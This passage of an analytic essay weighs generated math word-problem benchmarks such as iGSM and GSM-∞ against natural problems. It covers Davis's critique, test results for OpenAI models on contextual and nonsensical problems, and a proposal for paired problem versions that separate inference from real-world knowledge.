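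The third complaint is that real word problems require common sense. In a GSM8K problem that Davis quotes, Mrs. Lim milks her cows twice a day. She got 68 gallons yesterday morning, 82 in the evening, and 18 fewer this morning than yesterday morning. After selling some of the milk at $3.50 a gallon, she has 24 gallons left. The solver must find her revenue:

68 + 82 + (68 − 18) = 200 gallons collected
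200 − 24 = 176 gallons sold
176 × $3.50 = $616

The solver must know that selling milk reduces the stock and brings in money, which the problem never states. The solver must also recognize that "twice a day" is background information and not a reason to multiply by 2. iGSM has no such events. Ye and colleagues left them out to avoid problems that require knowing, for example, that a burning candle gets shorter.

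Davis asks why the researchers used word problems at all if language and the world don't matter. They could have trained their model on bare equations with the same remainder arithmetic. Davis would not have written the critique if they had presented the paper as a study of such equations.

### The case for a controlled setting

Davis anticipates the reply that the setting is simplified on purpose, much as physicists study idealized systems before complicated ones. A generator lets researchers isolate one ability, set the difficulty exactly, and know everything the model saw in training. Puduppully and colleagues still chose iGSM in 2026 because they could control the length of the reasoning and check each step automatically. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu, who created iGSM with Ye and colleagues, gave another reason in 2025: when researchers train small models on ordinary text, random variation often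 hides the differences between model designs.

This control made some findings possible. For example, a small model trained on problems with up to 21 operations solved 83–85% of problems with 32. Davis considers this unimpressive because the longer problems use the same kinds of sentences and only 1,587 different arithmetic facts. The criticism is fair in that the result shows generalization to longer problems but not to new kinds of problems.

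Davis also accepts the finding that the model almost never calculates an unnecessary quantity. Suppose a problem states that *X* = 3 + 2, *E* = 3 + *X* and *Y* = *X* + 2, and asks for *Y*. The model calculates *X* and *Y* and skips *E*, so it must have identified the necessary quantities before it started writing.

Bare equations would lack iGSM's implicit additions, which require the model to have learned, for example, that dance studios and film studios are both classrooms. But a model trained from scratch starts with no idea what "film studio" means, so invented words sorted into the same categories would have served equally well. The task is therefore richer than bare equations, but it doesn't depend on English.

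Davis also objects that a transformer (the type of neural network behind most language models) trained only on such problems is not a language model. Its success suggests that a large language model might be able to do the same, but its failures are weak evidence that models trained on varied text would fail too.

Ye and colleagues appear not to have answered Davis by name. The version of their paper published at a 2025 conference doesn't cite the review, but in it they added a defense of the remainder arithmetic, arguing that their conclusions would still hold if 2,003 replaced 23.

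The same paper acknowledges that iGSM may differ greatly from the text on which large models train. In that passage, which predates the review, it proposes having a language model rewrite the problems in more natural English while keeping their logic. This would address the stiff wording but would not make the underlying facts plausible. Someone would also have to check the rewritten problems, since GPT-4 changed the meaning of about one story in eight in the MathCAMPS study.

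Ye and colleagues also report that GPT-4 and GPT-4o make errors like those of their small model, such as calculating unnecessary quantities. This is some evidence that the findings apply more widely, although similar errors can have different causes.

The paper declines to apply its findings directly to models like GPT-4. But the abstract of a 2024 tutorial by Ye and colleagues describes a search for "universal laws of all LLMs", and their 2025 conference slides present iGSM as a dataset they made "to simulate GSM8k". Davis's criticism is much stronger against these descriptions than against the narrower claim that a small transformer can learn to plan a chain of calculations.

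### What GSM-∞ fixes

GSM-∞ meets some of Davis's complaints, although its designers don't cite the review.

| Complaint about iGSM | What GSM-∞ does | Resolved? |
|---|---|---|
| Confusing possessives | Uses phrases like "Penguin in South Zoo" | Mostly |
| Arithmetic that keeps only remainders | Uses ordinary arithmetic, with small positive values in the needed steps | Yes |
| A model that has never read ordinary text | Tests general-purpose language models | Yes |
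| Uniform sentences | Keeps one main sentence pattern | No |
| Implausible facts | Still sets birth rates equal to numbers of animals | No |
| No need for common sense | Requires some knowledge of categories, such as that eagles are animals | Only slightly |

Zhou and colleagues call the lack of linguistic diversity a key limitation and think natural variety is extremely difficult to program without a language model. Davis thinks it would be easy to write a generator of varied, idiomatic and plausible problems, but doesn't provide one.

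A plausible problem needs a believable situation as well as natural sentences. Davis suggests that, ideally, someone could know the stated facts, not know the answer, and want to find it. Mrs. Lim could easily be in that position. In GSM-∞'s eagle problem, someone would have to know that the total number of animals on one ranch, minus its eagles, equals the number of eagles on another farm, without knowing that total. Davis doesn't treat this as a serious fault, because established collections sometimes fall short of this ideal too.

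GSM-∞ problems can also be much longer than ordinary exercises. GSM8K's test problems average about 60 tokens. GSM-∞ uses only the four basic operations, so the main way to make a problem harder is to add steps, and each step usually needs another sentence. Even the long problems don't describe anyone selling, eating or breaking things, so a model could score well without knowing that a sale reduces the seller's stock.

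### How well do models use real-world knowledge?

Most research has not tested this kind of knowledge. Strohmaier and colleagues, who study mathematics education, reviewed 213 studies of language models and word problems published through 2024. GSM8K appeared in 146 of them, and only three reused classic problems from research on how people learn mathematics.

They then tested five OpenAI models on 287 problems, which they sorted into four types.

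| Type | Problems | Example | Acceptable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 213 | Four equal bags hold 36 cookies. How many are in each? | 9 |
| Contextual | 27 | How many 1-meter planks can Steve saw from five 2.5-meter planks? | 10, because two half-meter pieces don't make a plank |
| Weird | 20 | A third of the world's 27 unicorns live in the Scottish Highlands, and two-thirds of those are female. How many is that? | 6, or an objection to the premise |
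| Nonsensical | 27 | A ship carries 26 sheep and 10 goats. How old is the captain? | A refusal, or an answer that repairs the problem |

Each model attempted every problem five times, and a researcher judged the answers by hand. The table shows the share of acceptable answers on three of the four collections. The mathematics education set includes 20 problems from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. The last column covers 39 classic problems, nearly all of them contextual or nonsensical.

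| Model | GSM8K | Mathematics education | Classic problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 79.2% | 51.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.0% | 84.6% | 56.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 96.8% | 99.6% | 71.8% |
| o3 | 98.6% | 100.0% | 79.5% |
| GPT-5 | 98.0% | 97.9% | 80.0% |

o3 solved all 213 standard problems on every attempt. It also had a perfect score on the PISA problems, which students had answered correctly 41% of the time on average. Memorization is an unlikely explanation, because o3 did equally well on 20 new problems with the same mathematics in different settings.

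The models did worse when the answer depended on the situation described. o3 took the context into account in 85% of its answers to contextual problems, up from 47% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. One problem asks how many 1.5-meter ropes a man must tie together to stretch between poles 12 meters apart. Dividing gives 8, but the knots use up some rope, so he needs more. In 25 attempts by the five models, only one answer, from GPT-5, was correct. On nonsensical problems, o3 still calculated an answer from the given numbers 29% of the time.

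Some of these failures may reflect the models' assumptions about what the user wants. The prompt included the sentence "You're solving a mathematical word problem", which suggests that a numerical answer exists. In a 1980 study, 78% of first- and second-graders made the same assumption and calculated an age for the captain. Strohmaier and colleagues expect prompts that ask for realistic answers to help, and the earlier tests of GPT-4 on unreasonable problems support this. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so the scores don't show what the strongest models of late 2026 can do.

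Strohmaier and colleagues conclude that language models turn text directly into answers without forming any picture of the situation. They base this partly on the fact that models produce text one token at a time according to learned probabilities, but that doesn't rule out an internal representation of the problem. Ye and colleagues trained a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal state, on their iGSM model. Before the model wrote its solution, the probe predicted whether each quantity was needed for the answer with 95.5–99.6% accuracy on the harder set of problems. This is evidence that the model represents how quantities depend on one another, but not that it understands what planks or milk are.

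### When is knowledge part of the skill?

Everyday knowledge, such as the number of days in a week or the fact that leftover pieces of plank can't be joined, is part of the skill in some tests and a confound in others. It is a confound if a benchmark is meant to measure inference from stated premises. The problem doesn't state that Steve can't join the leftover pieces, so a model that answers 12 has not contradicted the text. Marking that answer wrong would penalize the model for missing a fact about carpentry.

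If the benchmark is meant to measure how well a model solves real problems, an answer of 12 should count as a failure, since Steve would end up two planks short. Applying the unstated fact is then part of the ability being tested, and removing the need for it would make the test less valid.

A designer can decide between these cases by asking whether a model without the knowledge would fail at what the score is meant to measure. Davis wants to know how well language models solve actual word problems, and for that purpose the common sense that iGSM leaves out is essential. To test whether a transformer can learn to plan a calculation, leaving it out is an advantage, because a model that plans correctly can't then fail for lack of common sense.

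How answers should be scored also depends on the claim the benchmark is meant to support. Strohmaier and colleagues judged 91.6% of o3's answers acceptable on SVAMP, a collection of simple arithmetic problems. Since o3 solved every standard problem, all its unacceptable answers came from the 26 weird or nonsensical problems in the sample of 100. SVAMP's answer key has a number for every problem, so it would count a sensible refusal as an error, and a model with worse judgment about real situations could score higher.

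### Testing both abilities with paired problems

A benchmark can support both claims if it includes controlled and natural versions of the same problems. For example, a designer could write Steve's problem in three versions.

| Version | Added sentence | Answer | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | None | 10 | Using knowledge that the problem doesn't state |
| Stated | "Steve cannot join leftover pieces." | 10 | Inference from a premise that fits everyday experience |
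| Reversed | "Steve can join leftover pieces into perfect planks." | 12 | Inference from a premise that conflicts with it |

A model that answers 12, 10 and 12 can reason from the stated premises but doesn't supply the missing fact itself. A model that answers 10 every time may be relying on everyday experience even when the text overrules it. Over many such problems, scores on the natural versions would measure real problem solving and scores on the other two would measure inference, so averaging all three would hide the difference.

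The added sentence also draws attention to the leftover pieces, so a model might have learned the fact but fail to use it without a hint. A fourth version could add only "Consider what happens to the leftover pieces." If this hint changes the answer from 12 to 10, the model had learned the fact but didn't use it.

Researchers can also pair whole studies, using a simplified setting to find an effect and ordinary data to test it. The abstract of *Beyond benchmarks*, a 2025 ICML talk, describes research that first worked out the idea of "catastrophic overtraining" in simplified models, then tested it at scale on real-world datasets. In catastrophic overtraining, training a model on more text makes it perform worse after later training for a specific task.

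Pairing generated word problems directly with natural ones works best when the calculations are short. Most GSM8K test problems need only three or four operations, and fewer than ten of the roughly 1,300 need nine or more. A generator can easily produce a 60-step problem, but a natural counterpart would be hard to find. Researchers could compare the two kinds at short lengths and use only generated problems at longer ones. Scores on the longer problems would be evidence only about inference from stated premises.
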